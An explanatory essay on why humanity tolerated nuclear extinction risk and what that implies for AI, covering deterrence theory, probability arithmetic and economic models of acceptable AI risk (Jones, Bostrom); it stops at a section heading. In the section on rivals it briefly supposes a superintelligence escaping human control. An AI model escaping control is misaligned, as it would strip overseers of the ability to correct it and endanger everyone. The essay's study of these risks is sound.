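# Why the Risk of Nuclear Extinction Has Been Tolerated, and What That Shows About AI

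## The nuclear risk since 1945 and the argument drawn from it

The world has faced some chance of nuclear war every year since 1945, and a smaller chance of a nuclear war that would kill everyone. Governments have never removed that danger, and most people have gone about their lives despite it. Some writers on artificial intelligence now cite this record as evidence that a society can live with a risk of catastrophe without alarm, while others think tolerating the nuclear risk was a mistake that humanity happened to survive and should not repeat with AI.

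### The weapons

The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert in July 1945. The next month it dropped one on Hiroshima and another on Nagasaki, killing well over 100,000 people. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since. The American monopoly lasted until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. By 1953 both countries had also tested thermonuclear weapons, or hydrogen bombs, which use an atomic explosion to fuse light atoms and so release far more energy. Many warheads in service today are about ten times as destructive as the two bombs dropped on Japan, according to *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (Scouras, 2019), a survey by an analyst at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory.

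*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a tally regularly updated for the Federation of American Scientists, estimates that the number of warheads peaked at about 70,300 in 1986. At the start of 2026, nine countries held about 12,187, and the United States and Russia had about 86% of them. *World nuclear forces*, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives the same total, but Kristensen and Korda write that too, so it is not an independent check. Most of the reduction came in the 1990s. The total is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they had already retired. The number available to the world's militaries, about 9,745, is growing again. Roughly 2,100 are on high alert, ready for use at short notice. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons,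 expired in February 2026.

### Deterrence

States with nuclear weapons keep them mainly for deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation whose harm to the attacker would outweigh its gains. A nuclear attack may destroy the weapons the victim meant to retaliate with, so the threat is credible only if enough of them would survive. For the American arsenal, Scouras starts with the total and subtracts the warheads in storage, then those that are neither on alert nor based where they could survive, then those lost by waiting out the attack, and finally those that would malfunction or fail to get through Russian defences. He argues that deterrence depends on the number of warheads that would still reach their targets, not on the size of the arsenal. In 1967 Robert McNamara, then US Secretary of Defense, wanted enough warheads to get through to destroy a third of the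 Soviet population and half of Soviet industry.

Mutual assured destruction is the condition in which each side can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, so neither gains by starting a war. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) dates the doctrine's restraining effect on the great powers to the late 1950s. Goldstein and Salib, in an essay for the legal site Lawfare, consider nuclear deterrence a central reason the superpowers never fought a total war. Scouras thinks deterrence may get too much of the credit.

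He also points out that deterrence works only as long as leaders fear that any use of a nuclear weapon could grow into a general holocaust. If a limited nuclear war were sure to stay limited, it would be less frightening and perhaps more likely. Some of the danger therefore helps prevent war, and a government that cuts its arsenal to make the worst war less terrible may make war itself more likely.

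A threat of retaliation also deters only someone who is considering an attack. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), written for the US Department of Defense, lists seven kinds of path to nuclear war. A state might strike to stop a rival from growing stronger (preventive war) or because it believes that an attack is imminent (preemptive war). A smaller conflict might escalate, or a third party might draw two others in. The remaining paths are accident, unauthorised launch and misinformation. Deterrence does little to prevent an accident. It can make a false warning more dangerous, because leaders who fear losing their weapons have a reason to fire before they know whether the warning is real.

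### Three events under one name

People use "nuclear war" for events that differ enormously in size. The smallest is the use of a single weapon in an attack by a state or a terrorist group. It might destroy a city, or it might be a demonstration shot or a high-altitude burst that kills few people. One question in a 2005 survey of experts by the office of US Senator Richard Lugar was about the chance of a nuclear explosion in an attack anywhere in the world within ten years, so the answers are not estimates of the chance of a world war.

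Scouras expects that a large nuclear war, with warheads falling on many cities, could kill billions. Many of the deaths might come from nuclear winter, the global cooling and crop failure that soot from burning cities would cause, though researchers dispute the size of that effect. Such a war would be a global catastrophe, meaning an event that kills a large share of humanity but leaves survivors. Researchers have not agreed on the minimum death toll for a global catastrophe. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) mentions one proposal of 10 million deaths and another of 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people today.

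Extinction means that nobody survives. It is easily confused with the previous meaning, partly because the term "existential risk", as the same review explains, covers both extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A war that permanently ended civilisation would therefore be existential even if millions of people survived. The public often makes no distinction. *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (Rendall, 2022) cites three Russian polls between 2015 and 2018 in which 75 to 80% of respondents agreed that a nuclear war between Russia and NATO would lead to human extinction. Scouras, by contrast, finds no credible scenario in which humans fail to survive and repopulate the earth.

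Talk about AI is loose in the same way. "Doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains.

### Multiplying and accumulating

The three events form a chain, because a nuclear war can cause extinction only if somebody first uses a weapon and the fighting then grows large. The yearly probability of extinction by this path is a product:

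P(extinction) = P(nuclear use) × P(large war, given use) × P(extinction, given large war)

Each factor after the first is a conditional probability, the chance of an event given that the previous one has happened. Purely for illustration, suppose that the annual chance of a large nuclear war is 1%, perhaps a 2% chance of nuclear use times a 50% chance that it escalates, and that such a war has a 1% chance of killing everyone. The annual probability of extinction is then 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%, which comes to about 1% over a century.

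The first of those figures is within the range that serious people defend. Rendall, a political scientist, thinks the annual risk of nuclear war is closer to one in a hundred than to one in a million. The second figure is much more uncertain. Two people who agree on how likely war is will differ by a factor of ten thousand on the risk of extinction if one puts the second figure at one in a hundred and the other at one in a million.

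The step from a year to a century needs a formula. If the chance of an event in any one year is p, the chance of getting through that year without it is 1 − p. The chance of getting through n years is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance that the event happens at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Annual probability | Over 10 years | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
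| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |

For small risks and short periods, this gives nearly the same result as adding up the annual risks. Over longer periods the two diverge. A 1% annual risk comes to 63% over a hundred years rather than 100%, because some centuries would have more than one event and others none. High annual risks accumulate very fast. Scouras applies the formula to the physicist Richard Garwin's estimate of a 20% yearly chance of nuclear terrorism against an American or European city, and gets about 90% within a decade.

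Rendall relies heavily on this arithmetic. He writes that any event with a non-zero probability is all but inevitable given long enough, and concludes that nuclear deterrence cannot last for ever. Scouras makes the same point but adds the condition that the annual likelihood must not be decreasing. If that likelihood starts at 1% and halves every ten years, the total chance of war levels off at about 18%. War is therefore all but inevitable only if conditions stay as they are. Rendall accepts that political or technological change might solve the problem first, but he argues that the change would have to be radical and that the record of the Cold War does not suggest there is much time.

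A large war also becomes nearly certain much sooner than extinction does. With the illustrative figures above, the average wait is a hundred years for a large war and ten thousand for extinction, and the first war would change every figure in the calculation long before then. The formula also applies only to a danger that recurs each year. The danger from AI may not accumulate in this way if it lies mainly in the period when people first build systems more capable than themselves.

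### The comparison with AI, and two arguments from it

Experts and officials often refer to the atomic age when they discuss superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best human experts at virtually all tasks. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes this habit and examines how apt the comparison is. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 academic works that draw explicitly on the nuclear case for lessons about governing AI.

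The best-known use of the comparison is a one-sentence statement released on 30 May 2023 with the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The cryptographer Martin Hellman, who had earlier estimated the yearly risk that deterrence would fail, also signed.

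The headline on the release described the two risks as "on scale" with each other, but the sentence that people signed is more modest. It gives no probability and leaves open whether nuclear war could cause extinction. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, took a hopeful view of the history, saying that the world had successfully cooperated to reduce the nuclear danger and should now put the same effort into AI. The two risks are still paired. In October 2026 a commission of the medical journal The Lancet presented its findings on global threats to health at the World Health Summit, and Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reported that the commission treated both dangers as unlikely but apocalyptic in scale.

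A signatory can accept the 2023 sentence and still draw either of two conclusions from the nuclear record. One may be called the argument for calm:

1. Since 1945 humanity has lived with a continuing risk of nuclear catastrophe, including some risk of extinction.
2. It was reasonable to live with that risk without treating it as an emergency.
3. The risk from AI is similar in kind and no greater.
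4. Therefore the risk from AI need not alarm us.

The gamble argument starts from the same fact:

1. Since 1945 humanity has lived with a continuing risk of nuclear catastrophe, including some risk of extinction.
2. To run that risk was a reckless gamble, and survival owed a good deal to luck.
3. Advanced AI would add another risk of similar kind and at least similar size.
4. Therefore we should not add it.

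People who argue for calm usually make a narrower argument than this. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, advises readers in *You will be OK* to live from day to day on the assumption that they will be fine, and not to dwell on outcomes they can't control, as most people could not control whether the Cold War led to total nuclear war. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, recalls that nuclear planners at the RAND Corporation, a US defence research institute, paid nothing into their retirement accounts because they did not expect to live to need them. He thinks a small but real risk of this sort should not overturn a person's life, but he makes an exception for anyone whose actions affect the risk, which includes legislators and the staff of AI companies. This seems sound as advice to private citizens, but it does not support premise 2 as a judgement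 on what governments did.

The fact that people tolerated the nuclear risk does not support the premise by itself either, since people tolerate many things unwisely. The argument also needs evidence that they were right to tolerate it, and the evidence usually offered is that humanity has survived. In February 2026 Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast on AI catastrophe, said that muddling through was "a proven strategy for nuclear risk". His guest Daniel Holz, a physicist who chairs the board that sets the Doomsday Clock, asked why that would not be true for AI. Both men worry about both dangers, so their exchange is a fair test of how natural the inference is.

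Those who speak of a gamble deny that survival proves so much. Rendall compares it to a safe landing, which the passengers owe mostly to the pilot and the engineers but partly to luck, and no airline can count on luck forever. *Narratives as catalysts of catastrophic trajectories*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies this idea to AI. It argues that humanity was lucky in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that there may be no such warning before the first AI disaster. The language of gambling has since reached a mass audience. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

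Simple arithmetic supports the gamble argument in one respect, since having lived with the nuclear risk does not make an independent risk from AI any smaller. If the nuclear risk in a given year is p and the AI risk is q, the chance of suffering at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), which is almost p + q when both are small. The argument still needs its second premise, though, and a defender of deterrence will reply that accepting the nuclear risk prevented a third world war.

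Both arguments need a third premise, about the size of the risk, and confusing nuclear war with nuclear extinction seriously distorts it. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic working on keeping AI systems under control, puts the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, Axios reported. Spread evenly, that is a little more than 1% a year, which is about the same as the illustrative chance of a large nuclear war used above and a hundred times the illustrative chance of nuclear extinction. Someone who says "we have lived with 1% a year before" would be comparing the death of everyone with a war that most of humanity might survive. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who calls all such numbers wild guesses, thinks AI doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", as Axios quotes him. He too is comparing AI doom with nuclear war, and his remark leaves open how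 it compares with the much smaller chance that such a war would kill everyone.

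## The view that the nuclear risk was worth running

Defenders of deterrence hold that governments ran a small risk of nuclear war to avoid a larger risk of another world war. Some of the public seems to have reasoned the same way. Rendall cites a study of British attitudes in the 1980s in which many people expected nuclear war in the long run, yet thought deterrence was the best available way to keep the peace for as long as possible. Whether the risk was worth running depends on how much war the weapons prevented, how likely they made a nuclear war, and how bad that war would have been.

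### Why nuclear weapons might keep the peace

The best-known case for this view is *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, by the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1981). Waltz began from the fact that the great powers had gone 35 years without a general war, when only 21 years had separated the two world wars. He credited the longer peace to the shift from several dominant powers to two, which meant each knew who its main adversary was, and to the fact that both had nuclear weapons.

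Waltz argued that the closer a state comes to defeating a nuclear power, the more it risks retaliation, so large gains are too dangerous to pursue and small ones are hardly worth a war. He also argued that leaders take more care when a mistake could destroy their country. He contrasts the caution of Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962 with the conduct of Britain and France in the 1850s, when they blundered into the Crimean War with little information, expecting an easy victory. A country that can retaliate also does not need extra territory as a buffer, which removes an old motive for conquest.

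Waltz also thought nuclear weapons made it easier to foresee how destructive a war would be. In 1906 a new British battleship, the Dreadnought, made older battleships obsolete, and changes like that left governments unsure who would win the next war. But a nuclear missile can still destroy a city after the enemy has built a better missile.

If deterrence failed anyway, he expected the fighting to end quickly, because leaders who had exchanged a few warheads would have strong reasons to stop. He conceded that an American-Soviet war that got out of control would be catastrophic, and that someone might reasonably prefer frequent, milder wars to rare, terrible ones. But he thought that choice was effectively gone once the United States had built the bomb.

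Waltz went further than most defenders of deterrence and welcomed the slow spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. Scott Sagan, his long-running opponent on this, expected accidents, miscalculation and the failings of military organisations to cause a disaster sooner or later. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate unfair because one disaster would be enough to prove Waltz wrong.

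### The threat that leaves something to chance

Nuclear deterrence is less credible when less is at stake. A government may well retaliate after a nuclear attack on its own cities, but it is harder to believe that it would start a suicidal war over something smaller, such as an ally's territory. The economist Thomas Schelling found a way around this problem, which he discussed in a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first edition 1960) entitled "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance".

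History News Network reproduces an illustration in which two people stand at the edge of a cliff, and if one falls, both do. The first to give in loses a large prize to the other. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can win by dancing closer and closer to the edge, showing a willingness to accept a higher chance of an accidental fall.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose, for illustration, that a disputed territory is worth 10 units to its defender and 4 to a challenger, and that nuclear war would cost each of them 100. A threat to start the war for certain means paying 100 to protect 10, and nobody will believe it. Now let the defender do something that creates only a probability r of war. Standing firm is worthwhile for either side as long as

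(1 − r) × value of the territory > r × 100

The defender can rationally accept a risk of up to about 9%, and the challenger only about 4%. If the defender puts forces on alert and so creates a 5% risk, the challenger should back down.

In a crisis, a government might send troops into the disputed area, disperse its bombers or begin a limited war. Each step raises the chance that an accident, a panic or a misjudgement by a junior officer will start a nuclear war that the government has not decided to fight. That chance has to be real for these steps to put pressure on an opponent, who would know that a government with perfect control of its forces could always stop short of nuclear war.

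Governments therefore created some of the nuclear risk since 1945 deliberately, because it made their threats effective, and they could not have removed all of it without weakening deterrence. In *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, Nye (2023) calls this difficulty a "usability paradox". A weapon deters only if it might be used, but a weapon that is easy to use risks terrible consequences. Schelling's reasoning explains why a rational government might accept danger, but it does not show that the danger will stay small, since the side willing to bear more of it has the advantage. People in countries outside the dispute bear the danger too.

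### Why no state could safely disarm alone

Each superpower might have preferred a world without nuclear weapons and still have been right not to disarm first. If only one had disarmed, the other could have threatened it with destruction at little risk to itself. A mutual promise to disarm would not have solved the problem, because a side that secretly kept a few bombs would have gained the same advantage.

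Scouras and a colleague analysed past crises between nuclear states and found that the side with the smaller arsenal was significantly less likely to win, although the data set was small and even the stronger side could not count on winning. Waltz was more sceptical about nuclear coercion. In 1967 McNamara defended a plan for missile defences partly by arguing that they would show Asian states that the United States would not let China blackmail them. Waltz replied that this argument overestimated what nuclear blackmail can achieve.

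The argument also justifies far fewer weapons than the superpowers built. Waltz himself thought that hundreds of warheads could destroy either the United States or the Soviet Union as a viable society, whatever defences it had. China has relied on an arsenal of about that size, as have Britain and France to a lesser extent. Anyone who defends the 1986 peak of about 70,300 warheads as a risk worth running has to show that numerical superiority had a worthwhile benefit, and Scouras describes that question as unresolved after seven decades of debate.

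### Whether the weapons prevented a third world war

Waltz (1990), in *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities*, called nuclear weapons "a tremendous force for peace". The US Department of Defense made a similar claim in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, with a chart starting in 1600 in which wartime deaths, as a share of world population, fall steeply after 1945. Scouras reports that he and his colleagues could not reproduce the chart from its cited source. The chart combined incompatible databases and grouped the years into periods of unequal length. When they corrected these faults, deaths since the Second World War looked much like those in many earlier periods, and quiet periods had usually followed earlier major wars too.

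Robert Rauchhaus tested the idea more formally in 2009. He compared pairs of states, year by year, in which both, one or neither had nuclear weapons, while controlling for other influences on war. War was much less likely when both states had the weapons. When only one did, disputes and wars were more likely. These results seemed to support the nuclear peace, at least between nuclear-armed states.

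In 2015, Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller challenged the finding that two nuclear-armed states are less likely to fight a war. The earlier work implied that they were about 2.7 million times less likely to do so, which suggests a problem with the method rather than an enormous effect. If a group contains no wars, a standard model can keep increasing the estimated effect without contradicting the data. Using methods better suited to rare events, Bell and Miller found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars. Pairs with one nuclear state were more prone to low-level conflict but not to war.

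An invented example shows why the record is such weak evidence. Suppose that a comparable pair of rivals without nuclear weapons goes to war once in 500 years on average. If ten such pairs were watched for thirty years each, the chance of seeing no war in those 300 years would be 0.998^300, or about 55%. One should therefore expect a record without wars whether the weapons did nothing or worked perfectly, so Bell and Miller's result does not refute Waltz.

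The political scientist Bear Braumoeller similarly concluded in 2019 that the absence of war among the great powers since 1945 could be chance. Rendall, who cites him, puts the modern average at about two great-power wars a century. That is roughly 2% a year, and at that rate the chance of 81 years without one is 0.98^81, or about 19%. The peace would have to last about 150 years before that chance fell to 5%, a common threshold for ruling out chance as an explanation.

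Even if the long peace was no accident, something other than nuclear weapons may have caused it. Mueller argued in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* that the superpowers had reason enough to avoid a major war without the bomb, since both remembered the last one. Waltz himself gave part of the credit to the fact that the world had only two dominant powers. His reasoning about how fear restrains leaders remains plausible, but nobody has measured how many wars it prevented, so a defender of the bargain has to estimate that number by judgement.

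### A break-even calculation

The following figures are purely illustrative. Suppose that without nuclear weapons there would be a 2% chance each year of a great-power war that kills 50 million people, and that deterrence removes this danger completely. It then saves 0.02 × 50 million, or 1 million, expected lives a year. Suppose also that a nuclear war would kill 2 billion. If p is the annual chance of such a war, the two sides balance when

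p × 2 billion = 1 million

so p = 0.0005, or 0.05% a year. That is one nuclear war every 2,000 years on average. Below that rate deterrence saves lives on balance, and above it deterrence costs lives.

The break-even point moves a good deal when one of the assumptions changes.

| Change to the example | Break-even annual chance of nuclear war |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05% |
| Deterrence removes only half of the 2% danger | 0.025% |
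| The conventional war would kill 200 million | 0.2% |
| The nuclear war would kill 200 million | 0.5% |
| The nuclear war would kill all 8 billion people | 0.0125% |

If the chance of nuclear war is nearer 1% a year, as Rendall thinks, the expected toll in the original example is 20 million a year, twenty times the number of lives deterrence saves. The conventional war it prevented would have to kill a billion people for the expected tolls to be equal. Waltz could answer that his critics overstate both the chance of nuclear war and its size. Either way, the case for the bargain requires a very low annual risk, and pointing out that deterrence is better than a world war does not show that the risk is that low. The calculation also ignores people not yet born. If nuclear war threatened their existence, counting them would lower every figure in the table.

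### Survival against other values

Counting deaths leaves out what many people during the Cold War thought they were defending. McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, observed that people tended to support nuclear weapons if they feared the Soviets more than nuclear war, and to oppose them if they feared nuclear war more.

The philosopher Gregory Kavka asked how a government should choose between risking nuclear war and risking Soviet domination when it cannot put reliable numbers on either. Decision theorists have a very cautious rule, called maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Nuclear war is worse than Soviet domination, so the rule favours disarmament. Kavka thought the rule took too little account of probability. He argued that if both options could end in disaster, and a government can tell only which disaster is more likely, it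 is reasonable to choose the option with the lower chance of disaster. He judged that America was less likely to suffer nuclear war under deterrence than Soviet domination after disarming alone.

Kavka's rule, which favours the option less likely to lead to disaster, works only if the two disasters are roughly equally bad. Suppose deterrence carries a 2% chance of nuclear war and disarmament a 20% chance of domination. The rule favours deterrence, but if nuclear war is more than ten times as bad as domination, deterrence has the greater expected harm.

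The journalist Jonathan Schell argued that no political stake was comparable to human extinction or could justify risking it. In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), he accepted that a nuclear war might not kill everyone but insisted, in a passage Scouras quotes, that it would be a misrepresentation "to say that extinction can be ruled out". He reasoned that people must be alive to enjoy freedom or any other political good, and that after extinction nobody would be left to try again. He treated the loss as infinite, so even a small probability of it gave an infinite expected loss.

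Schell relied on the destruction of the ozone layer, but Scouras does not think that this or any other known effect of nuclear war would kill everyone. That does not quite answer Schell, whose argument required only that extinction be possible. A more damaging objection is that treating extinction as an infinite loss cannot guide a choice when every option carries some chance of it. If unilateral disarmament might provoke a war, Schell would have to reject it as firmly as he rejects deterrence, unless he compares the probabilities.

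Joseph Nye, a political scientist who also served in the US government, made a third reply in his 1986 book *Nuclear Ethics*. He argued that people value freedom and democracy as well as survival, and that a society that gives one value absolute priority is likely to get that value "and little else", as Kirkus Reviews quotes him. Rendall objects that this leaves out how long each loss would last. Soviet rule over a conquered America might have ended within a few decades, whereas a nuclear holocaust could have done permanent damage. He compares the superpowers to Athens and Sparta, if those cities had been willing to wreck much of the planet over their quarrel.

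Nye defended deterrence only with conditions. In Diplomatic Courier's *Is Nuclear War Inevitable?* he sets out five maxims from the just war tradition: self-defence is a just but limited cause, nuclear weapons must never be treated as normal weapons, and governments must minimise harm to innocent people, reduce the near-term risk of war and try to rely less on nuclear weapons over time. When he returned to the subject in 2023, he still thought some risk was unavoidable and abolition was unlikely soon, and he saw the moral task as lowering the risk.

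*The Continuing Relevance of Nuclear Ethics* introduces and summarises the replies to Nye that *Ethics & International Affairs* invited. Sagan thought Nye had missed political changes that make the weapons more dangerous but also allow safer policies. Sharon Weiner argued that Nye expected too much rationality from the people who run deterrence and gave too little weight to luck. Joan Rohlfing called morally just deterrence a myth.

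Nye's position gives little support to the argument for calm. He accepts the nuclear risk only if governments keep working to reduce it, so his argument does not justify a government in running the risk once it stops that work.

### Benefits and rivals in the case of AI

Advocates of building advanced AI despite the danger give the same two reasons as advocates of nuclear deterrence. They say that there is something valuable to gain and that a rival will go ahead regardless. A comment on the LessWrong essay *On extinction risk over time and AI* gives the second reason from a laboratory's point of view: if one laboratory stops, another will probably build the system instead, and no single company can pause AI development worldwide.

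Whether this justifies going ahead depends on how likely the rival is to proceed and how much more dangerous the rival's system would be. Suppose the first superintelligence built determines whether humanity survives. A laboratory thinks its own system would carry a 10% risk of extinction and its rival's 20%. It also thinks that if it stops, the rival has a 90% chance of building superintelligence. Stopping then leaves a risk of 0.9 × 20%, or 18%, so building looks safer at 10%. If an agreement cut the rival's chance to 40%, stopping would leave a risk of only 8%, and building would be more dangerous.

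Governments can therefore try to change the rival's behaviour. The argument is also easy to abuse, because every laboratory can believe that it is the careful one, and they cannot all be right. It differs from the nuclear case in an important way, since an arsenal can deter a rival from using its own, but owning one superintelligence does not by itself keep another from escaping human control.

The essay rejects repeatedly risking extinction for growth or cures. It makes exceptions if AI might lower the total risk by reducing other dangers, or if the alternative might be worse than extinction, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny. Kavka and Nye considered a similar choice between destruction and domination.

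### How much extinction risk growth could justify

The economist Charles Jones has tried to work out what the benefits would be worth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises consumption per person by g = 10% a year but carries a chance δ of killing everyone for each year it runs. A social planner, whose aim is to maximise total expected welfare, should keep it running as long as

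δ × v ≤ g

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 by the standard estimates and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is roughly 6. It rises as people grow richer, because they have more to lose and extra consumption adds less to their welfare. The planner should switch the AI off when v reaches g/δ.

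With δ = 1%, that point is v = 10. How soon people reach it depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with the coefficient of risk aversion, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, without limit. The planner then runs the AI for 40 years, consumption rises 55-fold, and humanity takes a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, welfare has an upper limit, and the planner stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a cumulative risk of 4%. If δ is 2%, the planner never switches the AI on, whatever the value of γ in these examples. Jones says he made up both values of δ.

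His second model replaces the annual risk of extinction with a one-time risk, which people face when they adopt the AI. These are the highest one-time risks that the planner should accept.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% annual growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth, and death rates halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

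Because welfare has a ceiling, even infinite wealth is worth very little in the lower two rows. Longer life changes the answer far more because life is also what is being risked. The chance to live 200 years instead of 100 gives someone a reason to risk death that greater wealth alone does not. Nuclear deterrence likewise put lives at risk to save lives. But historians can at least debate which wars deterrence prevented, whereas the halving of death rates is an assumption about a technology that does not yet exist.

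Jones counts future people as well as those now alive, but discounts welfare that comes later. If AI brings only wealth, a planner who discounts less should accept less risk, and the acceptable risk approaches zero as the discount rate does. If AI also halves death rates, discounting less can raise the acceptable risk, because all later generations would live longer too. In one case with almost no discounting, it rises above 90%. That result is a reason for caution about the model, which treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Schell denied that the two are equivalent. Jones acknowledges that many people reject the equivalence and that doing so could lower the acceptable risk.

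He also leaves out the possibility of making AI safer before using it. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include safety progress during a pause. A correction in August 2025 reported that the original code had missed the best answers in some cases, and that pausing was optimal for some parameter values.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) estimates how much spending on AI safety is justified, assuming that companies will build the technology and counting only people alive today. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. Not all spending on safety would work, but in most of his scenarios it is worth devoting at least 1% of GDP to it every year for the next decade, and the average across his simulations is over 8%. The exceptions mostly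 combine a low risk with spending that does little to reduce it. He compares this with the nearly 4% of GDP that Americans gave up in response to Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%. An economist can therefore accept some risk from AI and still think that far too little is being done to reduce it.

### Whose lives the case for speed counts

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to make the dangers of superintelligence widely known, has since argued for accepting large risks to develop it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. He instead compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient with a fatal heart condition, since about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

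His simplest model compares life expectancies. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it with a probability x of killing everyone at once raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. Nearly all of that tolerance comes from the 1,400. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

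The 97% figure comes from comparing launching now with never launching. Launching later is also an option, so Bostrom's next model lets safety research reduce the danger over time. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, his formula puts the best moment to launch at the point when the risk has fallen to about 19%. Waiting another year would then cut the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2.5% of people would die in the meantime and lose their chance of a very long life. By the same formula, the wait is a little over nine years if the risk starts at 50%, and there is no wait if it starts at 5%.

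In more elaborate versions of his models, he allows for impatience, better quality of life and people's reluctance to risk the years they already have. Most of these versions still favour short delays. He expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the finished system to study, so his rough advice is to move quickly until then and be ready to pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He warns that a badly designed pause could drive the work into secret programmes or towards less scrupulous developers. He also says that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

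Bostrom counts only people who already exist, and their interests differ. An earlier AI launch would generally serve the old, the sick and the poor better than it would serve people who are young and comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Giving extra weight to the worst off strengthens the case for speed. These claims are about people's interests, which may differ from what they want. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls the push for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

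This calculation leaves out future generations. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reply apparently by Bostrom says that he would not endorse this viewpoint all things considered, but thinks it worth examining as part of a larger moral view. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) modelled the gamble as one made by humanity as a whole and was surprised to find that risks of a few per cent could be worth accepting. Selfish actors who valued only their own survival should accept higher risks, which Binder found worrying. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, if all possible future people count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely.

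## The view that the risk was left in place rather than accepted

Waltz, Kavka and Nye treated nuclear deterrence as a choice that a government could weigh and defend. Rendall doubts that governments or voters ever really made that choice. He calls nuclear war a "predictable surprise", a term the management scholars Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins use for a disaster that catches decision-makers unprepared even though they had all the information they needed to foresee it. Covid-19 was one, since experts had warned of a pandemic for years and governments were still not ready. Rendall thinks each government and generation has left the nuclear problem to the next. If he is right, people's long tolerance of the risk is no evidence that tolerating it was reasonable, because they never seriously weighed it.

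### Why a rare disaster gets too little attention

People tend to think a danger is serious if they can easily recall an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Rendall compares asteroids with plane crashes. Asteroid impacts are extremely rare, but one could kill much of the world's population, so by one estimate from the 1990s, the average American was about as likely to die from an impact as from a plane crash. Plane crashes seem the greater threat because they happen often enough for people to remember them.

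Nuclear war resembles the asteroid in this respect. Few people alive remember Hiroshima, and in a 2019 survey about a quarter of young Russians could not name any time someone had used the bomb. Many people may also have no concrete picture of what a nuclear war would be like. Vivid evidence would correct this, but it would come too late to prevent the war.

Years without a disaster also make people complacent. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, a run of successful flights had made NASA officials less worried about small flaws in its design. Countries around the Indian Ocean were unprepared for the 2004 tsunami, although such a tsunami could be expected there every two or three centuries. People take a long quiet period as proof that existing precautions work, even though such periods are normal for rare dangers.

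Other people's silence adds to the effect, because someone who raises a threat that nobody else is discussing can seem alarmist or tasteless. Some psychologists think people have a "finite pool of worry", in which case worrying about climate change would leave them less attention for nuclear war.

People are also poor at judging the size of a catastrophe. In one experiment that Rendall cites, participants judged a war that killed eight times as many people as another to be only twice as large. If this pattern always held, perceived size would grow with the cube root of the number of deaths, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The previous section's break-even example compared a conventional war that kills 50 million people with a nuclear war that kills 2 billion, forty times as many. The nuclear war would then seem only about 3.4 times as bad, and deterrence would seem justified at an annual chance of nuclear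 war of up to about 0.6%, rather than 0.05%. One experiment can't establish such a rule, but the example shows how someone could reason correctly about probabilities and still accept more than ten times too much risk.

### Experiments on psychic numbing

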